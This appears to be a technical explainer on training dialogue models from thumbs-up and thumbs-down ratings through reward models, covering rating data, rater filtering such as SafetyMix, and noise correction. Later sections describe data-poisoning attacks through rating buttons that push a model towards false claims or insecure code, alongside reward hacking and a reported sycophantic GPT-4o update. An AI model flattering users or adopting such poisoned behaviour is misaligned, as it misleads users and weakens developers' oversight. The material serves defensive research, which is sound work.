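# Training dialogue systems on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a reward model

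## What the method does and why ratings need converting

Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. A click on either is a rating, meaning one user's verdict, good or bad, on one reply. Hearts and similar reactions also count as ratings. Companies get ratings for free from people who wanted something from the chatbot, so they are an obvious source of training data. However, the standard way to train a language model requires examples of what to write, which ratings alone don't provide. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict ratings. They then run it on replies that nobody rated and use its scores to produce the training examples.

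### What fine-tuning needs

The language model that writes the replies (the dialogue model) starts out trained to continue text rather than to answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base is prompted with an unfinished sentence about the US president in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with irrelevant text about the calendar of 2009.

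To get replies instead, developers fine-tune the network on pairs $(x, y)$. Here $x$ is the context, meaning the conversation so far, and $y$ is a reply they would like to see in that context. Either a person or another model can write $y$; OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's fine-tuning as starting from ideal responses of both kinds. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make $y$ more probable given $x$, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by minimising

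$$L(x,y) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The formula has a slot for text and no slot for "good" or "bad". A training target is whatever goes into the text slot: an output that fine-tuning makes the dialogue model more likely to produce. (Or less likely. Some losses push the probability of a bad reply down, and the bad reply is then a target too, a negative one.)

A thumbs-up nearly supplies a target, since the reply that the user liked can serve as $y$. But the chatbot could already write that reply, and Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) warned in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* that training a model on its own output can simply reinforce its existing failures. The rating adds a way to select training data, because only the liked replies go into the training set.

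Most replies, though, have no rating to select on. Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first three and a half months of traffic. Users rated fewer than one in twenty of the chatbot's 2.76 million replies, with likes and dislikes about equally common. Feedback is typically rarer in mass products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on roughly 0.1% of its messages. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) repeats an estimate from other researchers that only 1 to 3% of users leave feedback such as thumbs. An unrated turn, meaning a reply without a rating together with the conversation before it, may be excellent or dreadful, and the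 log doesn't record which.

A thumbs-down marks one reply as bad but doesn't show which of the many other possible replies would have been better. Even a written complaint can have this problem. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) give the example "You are talking nonsense!", which is little help in finding the right reply.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, put numbers on the difference. They planted an error in sound replies, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail, and asked a model to revise the result. Feedback that explained the fix raised the share of repaired replies by 9 percentage points for a larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) and by 32 for a smaller one (Qwen3-8B), compared with no feedback. Feedback that stated only that the reply was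 wrong, which is a thumbs-down in words, raised it by 3 and 10 points. So the bare signal is worth something, about a third as much. (The models revised on the spot, without any training, so the experiment measures how much information the feedback holds and not how much fine-tuning can extract from it.)

The easiest feedback to train on is a correction, a better reply written by the user, because it can be used directly as $y$ in the formula. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) collected many corrections for *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, but from paid crowdworkers. Ordinary users are unlikely to write one every time the chatbot makes a mistake.

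### The reward model

A reward model takes a context and a reply and returns a score. In this method, the score estimates the probability that the reply is good, or that a user would give it a thumbs-up. Some papers call such a model a satisfaction classifier. The reward model can be much smaller than the dialogue model whose replies it scores. The one in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* had 311 million parameters, about a tenth as many as most of the dialogue models in the same experiments.

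Training it is ordinary two-way classification. Let $s$ be 1 for a reply with a positive rating and 0 otherwise, let $u(x,y)$ be the model's raw output, and let $\sigma$ be the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one reply, as Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, write it, is

$$-\big[\,s\log\sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\,\big].$$

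The score's meaning depends on which replies are labeled 0. Xu and colleagues used thumbs-down clicks as the 0s for BlenderBot 3's ratings, so their score can be read as the chance that a reply is good, given that someone rated it. Han and colleagues gave a 0 to every reply without a heart, so their score estimates the chance that a reply gets a heart. Many good replies therefore enter their training data as 0s.

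Once trained, the reward model can score the unrated turns. Developers pick a cut-off, such as 0.5, and label turns that score above it good and those below it bad. A label assigned this way is called a predicted label, since it comes from the reward model rather than a person.

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses a reward model, but feeds it different data. Lambert gives the recipe in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. The preferences usually come as pairs. An annotator reads two replies to the same context and picks the better one, $y_c$, over the other, $y_r$. The usual loss, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

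$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every reply in one conversation leaves the loss unchanged, so a single score doesn't show whether a reply is acceptable. This matters in practice, as Nie and colleagues found that their preference model gave systematically lower scores to longer conversations. A model trained on single ratings does have a scale from bad to good, which labelling a log requires.

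When two replies are compared as a pair, both answer the same message, so the topic and the user's mood cancel out. They don't cancel out between two ratings, which usually come from different people in different conversations. Hearts on Meta AI, for example, cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, so a reward model can learn to favor those topics instead of good replies. A thumbs-down also doesn't come with a better reply, as a pair does. But ratings are plentiful in absolute terms, and they come from actual users, who Han and colleagues argue often want different things from annotators following a company's guidelines.

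### The procedure, step by step

In an invented conversation, a user writes that some tomato seedlings are leaning towards the window, and the chatbot suggests turning the pot a little each day. The user then asks how often to water the seedlings, and the chatbot replies that it loves pizza and asks about favourite toppings. The user clicks thumbs-down on the pizza reply but leaves the advice about the pot unrated.

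1. Collect the ratings. The developers' log now holds two turns, the pot turn with no rating and the pizza turn with a bad one.
2. Clean them. Some people click carelessly, and some reward a chatbot for being offensive. Developers look for raters whose clicks keep clashing with everyone else's and drop them. This user's other ratings look sensible, so the thumbs-down stays.
3. Train the reward model on the ratings that survive. The pizza turn is one example with $s=0$ among many thousands from other users.
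4. Label the unrated turns. The reward model gives the advice about the pot a score of, say, 0.93, and the turn gets the predicted label "good".
5. Build the targets. The advice about the pot becomes the $y$ for its context. The pizza reply leaves a choice. Developers can throw it away, keep it as a negative target, or find a better answer to the watering question ("when the top of the soil feels dry") and train on that.
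6. Fine-tune the dialogue model on the new targets, normally mixed with older training data so that it keeps its other skills.
7. Test the new model against the old one, preferably with human judges. A model trained towards a score will tend to look good on that score.
8. Redeploy, and go back to step 1. The new model makes new mistakes, and the old ratings do not cover them.

JUICER, the system Shi and colleagues built, follows steps 3 to 6 in this order and uses an extra model to write the replacement replies. Step 8 also seems worthwhile, because Xu and colleagues got their best automatic scores in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* by training on conversations from a second round of deployment.

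Mistakes in one step affect later steps. For example, if the reward model had learned from step 3 that people like chatting about food, it would label other users' unrated pizza replies as good in step 4, and the dialogue model would learn to write more of them in step 6.

### Four uses of the same score

Labelling logged turns, as in step 4, is the least risky use of the reward model. The deployed chatbot wrote those replies before anyone had trained the reward model, so they were not optimised to exploit its errors. The reward model will mislabel some turns, but it has not made bad replies more common in the logs.

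A reward model can also be used at run time. The dialogue model drafts several replies, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If a user asks about watering, the chatbot might draft one reply about dry soil and four about pizza, and the user would get the one about soil. This reranking doesn't change the dialogue model, so, as Xu and colleagues point out, it depends on at least one draft being good.

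Developers can do the same drafting and scoring before deployment and use the highest-scoring replies as fine-tuning targets, a method called rejection sampling. Nie and colleagues generate a batch of replies to each logged prompt and keep the best one if its score exceeds a threshold. Unlike labelling old logs, this can produce a target that no user has seen.

Finally, the score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The dialogue model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the dialogue model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This can resemble rejection sampling. At each step of their reinforcement learning, Han and colleagues drew four candidate replies and updated on the selected one. But they ran about 10,000 steps, and the replies kept coming from a model that earlier scores had already shaped,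 which gives any quirk that the reward model overrates time to grow. When the score rises but what it was meant to measure does not, researchers call this reward hacking. Han and colleagues, at Meta, used predicted hearts as one of three rewards, whereas Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, judged their thumbs-up predictor unsuitable as a direct reward and used it to rank candidates instead.

### From the self-feeding chatbot to deployed products

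Using a classifier to choose which conversations to learn from goes back at least to the "self-feeding chatbot" of Hancock and colleagues in 2019. Their classifier estimated whether the user was satisfied. If so, the user's next message became a training target; if not, the chatbot asked what it should have said. Imitating the user makes sense in small talk, where both sides play the same part, but much less sense for an assistant, whose users mostly issue requests. The chatbot also picked each reply from a list of 127,712 rather than composing it. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2022) brought the idea to a public website, with plans to retrain in large batches rather than update the model live. Two other Meta studies that year, on correcting bad replies and on comparing types of feedback, relied mainly on crowdworkers rather than ordinary users. In 2023, *BlenderBot 3x*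 used a reward model trained partly on the public's ratings and drew new training targets from the deployment logs. All these dialogue models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the experiments show how the parts fit together better than they show how much a current model would gain.

In 2025 and 2026, companies with much larger products described training on user reactions in combination with other signals. Meta trained Meta AI on predicted heart reactions. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI thinks the new signal probably contributed. Nie and colleagues developed fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, using annotators' comparisons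 as the main reward and predicted thumbs-ups as a secondary one.

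## Checking the ratings and discarding unreliable raters

Before training a reward model, developers need to know how many ratings they have, how often an independent reader would agree with them, and whether the unreliable ones come from particular people. The 2022 BlenderBot 3 deployment is a useful example because Meta published the conversations and paid people to judge thousands of the replies again.

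### How often people rate

Xu and colleagues report that 31% of BlenderBot 3's users left at least one rating and that 19% of conversations contain one. A conversation averaged 23 messages, about half of them the chatbot's. Users liked roughly 2% of its replies and disliked roughly 2%. After a thumbs-down, users were asked to pick a reason from a menu. Nearly half of the dislikes were for nonsensical replies, about two-fifths for off-topic ones, and one in twenty for something inappropriate.

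Those rates are high, probably because these people had come to try a research prototype. A permanent banner told them that the system had flaws and that their feedback could help fix it. People rate less often at work. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%) and 2% of conversations.

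The balance of likes and dislikes varies too. In samples of ratings from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, 76% were thumbs-ups in October 2024 and 73% in November, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026). The same paper warns that people who click are a self-selected group and that the conversations they rate may differ from ordinary ones. (Sincere users also favor certain moments for clicking, such as the end of a chat, which matters most when a developer optimises a chatbot directly against predicted ratings.)

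### How far other readers agree

To check BlenderBot 3's ratings, Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each sampled reply good or bad and took the majority vote. The last two columns below split the conversations by how much offensive text they contained.

| What the user clicked | Share of replies | Judged good, all | Judged good, standard conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
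|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.5% | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 2.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 1.0% | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 0.8% | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 0.2% | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 0.1% | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |

The ratings contain information, but a thumbs-down contains much more than a thumbs-up. Crowdworkers judged 17.5% of unrated replies bad, compared with 10.3% of liked replies and about 51% of disliked ones, weighting the four reasons for a dislike by how often users chose them. The drop for liked replies is modest because most replies were fine to begin with. Compared with unrated replies, the odds of a bad verdict were about five times as high for disliked replies, while the odds of a good verdict were not quite twice as high for liked ones.

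Half of the disliked replies looked good to the crowdworkers. Overall, about 70% of the ratings match the crowdworkers' verdict, only slightly better than the 68% or so that would match if every rated reply were called good. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on good replies and on bad ones) is a fairer measure here, and the ratings score about 74% on it. Most replies that crowdworkers thought were bad had got a thumbs-down, but so had more than a third of the replies they thought were good.

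Agreement between crowdworkers and users also varies with the reason the user picks from the menu. It is highest for "off topic", which an outsider can usually check by reading the previous message. Crowdworkers rejected fewer than a third of the replies that users had marked down for an "other" reason.

### Why a disagreement need not be the user's mistake

A click that clashes with the crowdworkers' ratings isn't necessarily an error, because the user knows things that the crowdworkers don't, such as why they asked the question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe, gets a good one, and then complains that it should have been vegan. They describe this feedback as useful for personalisation but unsuitable for general training. An outside reader would call the recipe good, and it would suit most people.

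A complaint about a response often applies only to the person who made it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort written complaints from real conversations by whether each should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It classified only 48% as applying to everyone, and a human who reviewed a sample of its decisions agreed with 86% of them. A thumbs-down comes without a written complaint, so nobody can sort it this way. Some of the "wrong" dislikes in BlenderBot 3's logs are presumably correct reports of what one person wanted.

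Ratings can also differ because of taste, even when everyone understands the request. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) examined 33 dialogues in which a user's satisfaction score and a third party's differed by at least two points. Where users had suggested improvements, the main cause of the gap was a difference in patience with the length of the replies. Letting the annotators revise their scores after consultation brought the absolute scores closer to the users', but barely improved agreement about which of two dialogues was better. *Online vs Offline* (2024) describes a similar result by Komatani and colleagues, who found that participants in a conversation and outside annotators perceive it quite differently.

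An outside judge can also miss a real fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took real complaints and had a model revise each reply twice, once with the complaint in view and once without. They looked only at cases where the complaint had led to a fix that the other revision lacked. A strong language model judge preferred the fixed reply in 34% of cases when a large model had written the revisions, and in 54% when a small one had. The judge was a model, not a crowdworker, and human annotators often disagreed with the automatic check for whether a real complaint had been fixed. In the experiments with planted errors, where that check was much more reliable, the judge still chose wrongly or called a tie in 45% of the large model's cases. Agreement with an outside judge is therefore a rough guide to the quality of a rating, and it works better for finding users whose ratings are consistently strange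 than for discarding single ratings.

### Hostile conversations and hostile ratings

Xu and colleagues roughly estimated how many of BlenderBot 3's users were hostile by running a safety classifier over the conversations. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which put about 60,000 conversations in the adversarial group and 168,000 in the standard group. The cut-off is arbitrary, and lowering it to 1% raises the adversarial share from 26% to 47%. At 1%, a single flagged message is enough to make any conversation of fewer than 100 messages adversarial.

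The two groups of users wrote differently. Crowdworkers judged 75% of the human messages good in standard conversations and 46% in adversarial ones, where 23% were inappropriate. The chatbot's replies differed less, with 86% judged good in standard conversations and 77% in adversarial ones. The setting seems to have contributed to the hostility. Conversations were much less adversarial when Meta tested the site on a small audience recruited through advertisements, before the press coverage of the launch.

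Hostile users differed from other users less in their ratings than in their language. In adversarial conversations, a like was weak evidence that a response was good, as the share of good responses rose only from 76.6% to 80.9% with a like. But dislikes for nonsense and for going off topic agreed with the crowdworkers slightly more often than in standard conversations. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback from hostile conversations may be genuine. The code they released with the data has an option to delete every conversation that contains an offensive message. This is simple and safe, but it discards many honest ratings.

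A better filter would look at the ratings themselves, and how the errors are spread across users matters. Suppose that 10% of ratings are wrong. If the errors are random slips, each reply is still more likely to get the right rating than the wrong one, and a reward model with enough data will mostly learn the right pattern. If instead a tenth of the users give only wrong ratings, the errors can concentrate on the topics those users care about, which is worse for the reward model. But these errors are also easier to find, because each of those users has a history of wrong ratings.

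### The SafetyMix benchmark

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a benchmark for testing how well unreliable raters can be detected from the patterns they leave in their ratings. A model must learn to tell safe text from unsafe text when some of the people labeling it are hostile. The labels are "safe" and "unsafe" instead of thumbs, but the problem is otherwise similar, with the advantage that the true answers are known.

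Each kind of user has a transition matrix, which holds four probabilities. If $q(b\mid a)$ is the chance that the user gives label $b$ to text that is really $a$, the matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix}q(\text{safe}\mid\text{safe}) & q(\text{safe}\mid\text{unsafe})\\ q(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{safe}) & q(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{unsafe})\end{bmatrix}.$$

In the data, a 0 stands for safe and a 1 for unsafe. An honest user, or helper, has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. A user who always gives the opposite label has it the other way round. The benchmark's standard troll flips 80% of labels, so the matrix is

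$$\begin{bmatrix}0.2 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 0.2\end{bmatrix}.$$

Ju and colleagues tried several other hostile types:

- The master troll also flips 80% of labels, but on text written to fool a classifier, such as an insult without any rude words.
- The lazy troll gives a random label 80% of the time. Half of the random labels happen to be right, so 40% of this user's labels are wrong.
- The safe troll marks everything safe, and the unsafe troll marks everything unsafe.
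- The gaslight troll posts only unsafe text of the hard-to-spot kind, and marks all of it safe.

The safe troll and the gaslight troll have the same matrix, since both turn every label into a 0. They differ only in what they post, but this difference matters a great deal.

Each training set had only 200 utterances, at about ten per user, so there were about 20 users, half of them hostile. The classifier had only 128 million parameters. Ju and colleagues kept the training set small because the task is too easy otherwise. They tested on 1,000 correctly labelled utterances and measured balanced accuracy, so an error rate of 50% is no better than guessing.

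Ordinary training gave an error rate of 4% when all users were honest and 31% when standard trolls replaced half of them. In that mixture 40% of all labels are false, and a 60:40 majority of correct labels provides little to learn from with only 200 examples. When half the labels are false, they carry no information about which answers are correct, and the error rate reached about 50%.

### Ways to discard ratings

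All the removal methods rely on cross-validation. The developer splits the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. Repeating this for each part produces a prediction for every label from a model that was not trained on that label. A label that differs from its prediction may be wrong.

*Removing examples* means dropping each label that clashes. *Removing users* means counting how often each person's labels clash and dropping everything from anyone above a threshold. The first method doesn't account for the user's record, though a clash with a usually reliable user may be the model's error. The second discards good labels, since a hostile user who flips 80% of labels still gives 20% correctly. Ju and colleagues therefore also combined the two, dropping the worst users entirely and then the clashing examples from everyone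 else.

A softer option is to score each label using both the label itself and the user's record:

$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,g(U(x)\setminus x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the cross-validated model gave to the label the user chose. If the model predicts a 1 with probability $p$, then $f$ is $p$ for a user who chose 1 and $1-p$ for a user who chose 0. $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other examples. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much $f$ counts relative to $g$, and at $\alpha=1$ only $f$ counts. The developer removes examples that score below a threshold.

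Suppose two invented users, A and B, each give a thumbs-up to a reply that the model thinks is 40% likely to deserve one, so $f=0.4$ for both ratings. User A's other ratings have $f$ values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.8. User B's are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.2. With $\alpha=0.5$, A's thumbs-up scores $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.8=0.6$ and B's scores 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 therefore removes only B's rating, whereas filtering each rating on its own $f$ alone would have removed both. B's other ratings can still be kept if the model finds them likely enough. For example, a thumbs-down from B with $f=0.95$ would score 0.575 and stay, even if the rest of B's ratings still averaged 0.2.

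The table below gives the error rates. For the last column, Ju and colleagues used the true answers to remove the hostile data, which shows the best result any removal method could achieve.

| Hostile half | Ordinary training | Remove examples | Remove users | Remove both | Soft per-user score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all honest) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Standard troll | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
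| Master troll | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Safe troll | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe troll | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Lazy troll | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Gaslight troll | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Removing users and examples together was the best or joint best of the four methods against every hostile type. It cut the error rate for standard trolls from 31% to 12%, against a floor of 8%. It caught 83% of the hostile examples, but 46% of what it removed was sound. Losing that much sound data is worthwhile when half of the users are trolls, but cleaning raised the error rate by one percentage point when nearly everyone was honest (first row). The soft score did not raise the error rate in that case.

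Ju and colleagues also tried flipping the suspicious labels instead of deleting them. This did worse against standard trolls, at 23% compared with 19% for deletion. If a model often mistakes correct labels for false ones, flipping does more damage than deletion because it makes those correct labels false.

### Unsafe text marked safe

Every removal method made results worse against gaslight trolls, probably because cross-validation has no outside source of truth. It compares some users' labels with the predictions of a model trained on other users' labels. Here, almost all the hard unsafe text in the training data comes from the trolls, who label it safe. Each cross-validated model therefore learns that such text is safe, and its predictions match the trolls' held-out labels.

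The honest users look suspicious instead. Only about a tenth of what they post is unsafe, which is around ten examples in a training set of this size. A model trained on dozens of unsafe messages marked safe may well predict "safe" for these examples too, and their correct labels are then removed. This leaves the final classifier with even fewer correct examples of unsafe text than ordinary training would. The detection figures for removing examples fit this account. The method found only 12% of the gaslight trolls' examples, and 71% of what it flagged came from honest users. Ordinary training kept the honest labels, and the trolls had not mislabelled any safe text.

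Removing whole users had the highest error rate of all, 38%, even though it reportedly flagged 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples and no honest ones. Ju and colleagues do not explain this. My guess is that false labels in the small validation set, which is used to decide when to stop training, may be part of the cause.

Gaslight trolls are also the most realistic hostile type for a chatbot with rating buttons. They correspond to people who coax the chatbot into saying something vile and then give it a thumbs-up. Relying on agreement among ratings gives a developer no protection if these people supply most of the ratings on vile replies. A modest number of trustworthy labels on those replies would help, as would a separate safety classifier trained on other data.

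### Filtering with real raters

Evidence from real users supports the SafetyMix results but is more limited. Ju and colleagues had crowdworkers label 527 human messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. Scoring each message together with the same person's other messages identified the bad ones more accurately than scoring it alone. This confirms that rude people tend to be rude repeatedly. The experiment involved no ratings, so it didn't directly test whether people who give false ratings do so repeatedly.

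Xu and colleagues then used the method on BlenderBot 3's real ratings. They dropped users whose clicks disagreed too often with cross-validated predictions, and the reward model's accuracy rose by a little over one percentage point. The improvement was far smaller than on SafetyMix, as expected when fewer than half of the ratings are malicious and much of the remaining disagreement is a matter of taste.

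Sparse ratings also limit this method. SafetyMix had about ten labels per user. BlenderBot 3's rated conversations average about two and a half ratings each, and the Google developers gave about half a rating each in nine weeks. Suppose an honest user's ratings clash with the model's predictions 30% of the time, and the developer drops anyone with a clash rate above 60%. With ten ratings per user, this rule wrongly drops about 1% of honest users. With two, it drops the 9% whose ratings both clash. Someone who has rated only once can't be assessed this way. Per-user filtering therefore suits products with regular, logged-in users. It mainly catches unreliable users who rate often, and these users can also do the most damage.

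Discarding raters also changes what the remaining ratings represent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of removing highly inconsistent annotators from human feedback data. This flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators who made random errors should have moved the averages much less, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency leans systematically in particular directions. The annotators they removed had contradicted themselves, but a filter based on agreement with a model also removes people who are consistent and want something unusual. It would be sensible to read a sample of the discarded users' conversations before deleting them.

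### Correcting ratings instead of discarding them

A developer who can obtain some trustworthy labels can also estimate how unreliable each rating is and adjust the training loss to match. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) does this for noise that depends on the reply. For example, a reply that ignores an explicit instruction will get fairly consistent ratings, while one that offers sympathy instead of practical advice will get mixed ones.

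For each reply, let $\mu$ be the chance that a deserved thumbs-up arrives as a thumbs-down, and $\nu$ the chance of the opposite mistake. Neither can be worked out from the noisy ratings alone. Pan and colleagues therefore train a small network to estimate both, and adjust it until the ratings, once corrected with its estimates, resemble the trusted labels on similar replies. Let $\ell_1$ be the reward model's ordinary loss if the right label is "good" and $\ell_0$ its loss if the right label is "bad". The corrected losses for a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down are

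$$\tilde\ell_{\text{up}}=\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1-\mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu},\qquad \tilde\ell_{\text{down}}=\frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0-\nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

With $\mu=0.1$ and $\nu=0.3$, the corrected loss is about $1.17\,\ell_1-0.17\,\ell_0$ for a thumbs-up and $1.5\,\ell_0-0.5\,\ell_1$ for a thumbs-down. A good reply gets a thumbs-up 90% of the time and a thumbs-down 10%. When the two losses are averaged in those proportions, the $\ell_0$ terms cancel and leave exactly $\ell_1$, the loss a correct label would have given. The correction fails as $\mu+\nu$ approaches 1, because its denominator goes to zero. When the sum reaches 1, the rating is unrelated to the quality of the reply, so no formula can recover that quality from it.

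Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and corrupting the rest. In the noisiest result, on HelpSteer, a reward model trained naively on the corrupted labels had an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of −0.19, which is worse than always predicting the average. CleanRM reached 0.34, and the best of the 20 other noise-handling methods reached 0.29. Assuming the same error rate for all replies gave only 0.10. On the other two datasets, the naive model did better and CleanRM improved on it by less, from 0.38 to 0.48 and from 0.65 to 0.80. However, the noise was simulated and varied from reply to reply in exactly the way CleanRM assumes. CleanRM also doesn't account for who gave each rating.

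*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does account for that by estimating a reliability score for each annotator together with the probable true labels, then using the scores to scale how strongly each example changes the model. This resembles the soft per-user score, but it depends on several annotators judging the same items. Chatbot users rarely rate the same replies, because each user rates replies in a private conversation.

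### Deliberate poisoning

Trolls in SafetyMix make up half of the users and have no particular target. A more worrying attacker is one person who hides among thousands of honest users and wants to change how the chatbot handles one subject. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is possible in principle using only the chat window and the rating buttons. By rewarding chosen outputs, a simulated attacker could make a model more likely to endorse invented facts and false financial news, and to write insecure code. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check would not have caught the attack.

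Ordinary ratings did little to dilute the poisoned ones. In the financial news experiment, the model chose the false answer to a multiple-choice question 34% of the time without poisoned ratings and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, not their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction on one subject, while the ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. If so, having more users doesn't by itself protect a product from this attack.

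The multiple-choice results may not carry over to a deployed chatbot. The models had 7 billion parameters, they trained directly on the ratings without a reward model, and nobody filtered the raters. The effect was also much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For invented facts and false news, it went back to its original answers at ordinary volumes of poisoned ratings, and in a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers with 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, presumably because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and needed little training to favour it.

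*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap with pairs of replies. After training on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned, models learned to some extent to assign more probability to the attacker's preferred replies, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote for new prompts.

No one has tested whether per-user filtering would stop such an attack. It might catch an account used only for the attack. But on an obscure subject, the attacker's ratings may be the only ones, and then the cross-validated model learns from some of them to treat the others as correct, much as it does with gaslight trolls. An attacker can also spread the ratings over many accounts that each rate other things normally.

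The social network X has had to deal with coordinated raters on Community Notes, where users rate fact-checking notes on posts. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) analyses how attackers could manipulate those ratings and how much each defence hinders them. One defence excludes the most active 0.1% of raters, which catches accounts that attackers reuse too often. Another, which X has deployed, uses ratings from a random sample of users. If the sample is 1% of users, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number into it. A chatbot company could similarly ask randomly chosen users to rate a reply and give their answers more weight than volunteered clicks. Attackers couldn't choose to be asked, though the company would get fewer ratings this way.

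## Training the reward model on ratings

After filtering the raters, the developer has a table in which each row holds the conversation so far, the reply, and a rating of 1 or 0. Fitting a classifier to this table is routine. The harder decisions are about the data, especially what to do with replies that nobody rated.

### From a language model to a classifier

Developers rarely train a reward model from scratch. They take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer. Normally that layer takes the network's internal summary of the text, a vector $h$ of several thousand numbers, and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its replacement, a classification head, produces a single number:

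$$u(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)+b.$$

The weights $w$ and $b$ are new, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. (Some developers freeze the network and train only the head, which is cheaper.)

Han and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message and the reply. For Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues also put the character's instructions at the start of the input, since a sulky reply may suit a sulky character. The input can also include the user's next message, but only when scoring logged conversations, because a newly generated reply has no next message yet. Nie and colleagues also mostly used an 8-billion-parameter model, which they found large enough to fit the user signals. Xu and colleagues used a 400-million-parameter model for BlenderBot 3x. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same data was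 only 0.3 percentage points more accurate, and it was slower.

The training loss is the same cross-entropy as before, averaged over all ratings. If $q=\sigma(u)$ is a reply's score, the loss for that reply is $-\log q$ for a thumbs-up and $-\log(1-q)$ for a thumbs-down. At a score of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if the user clicked thumbs-up and 2.30 if the user clicked thumbs-down, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The derivative of one reply's loss with respect to $u$ is $q-s$, where $s$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. At a score of 0.9, a thumbs-down therefore pushes $u$ down nine times as hard as a thumbs-up would push it up.

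This loss also determines what the score means. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between certain replies, so it gives them all the same score $q$, and users liked 70% of them. The average loss on these replies, $-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$, is lowest at $q=0.7$. A well-trained model's score is therefore the fraction of such replies that users liked in the training data, which both developers and users can make unlike ordinary traffic.

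### Splitting the data

Developers train on most of the ratings, use a small portion to decide when to stop, and keep another for the final test. Xu and colleagues used 84%, 8% and 8%. Splitting individual ratings at random is risky because two ratings from the same conversation share most of their text, so a model can do well on one by memorising the other. A user who dislikes everything makes this worse, because a model that learns to recognise their writing style will predict the held-out thumbs-downs without having learned anything about the replies. Putting all of a user's turns in the same portion prevents both problems. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they did this.

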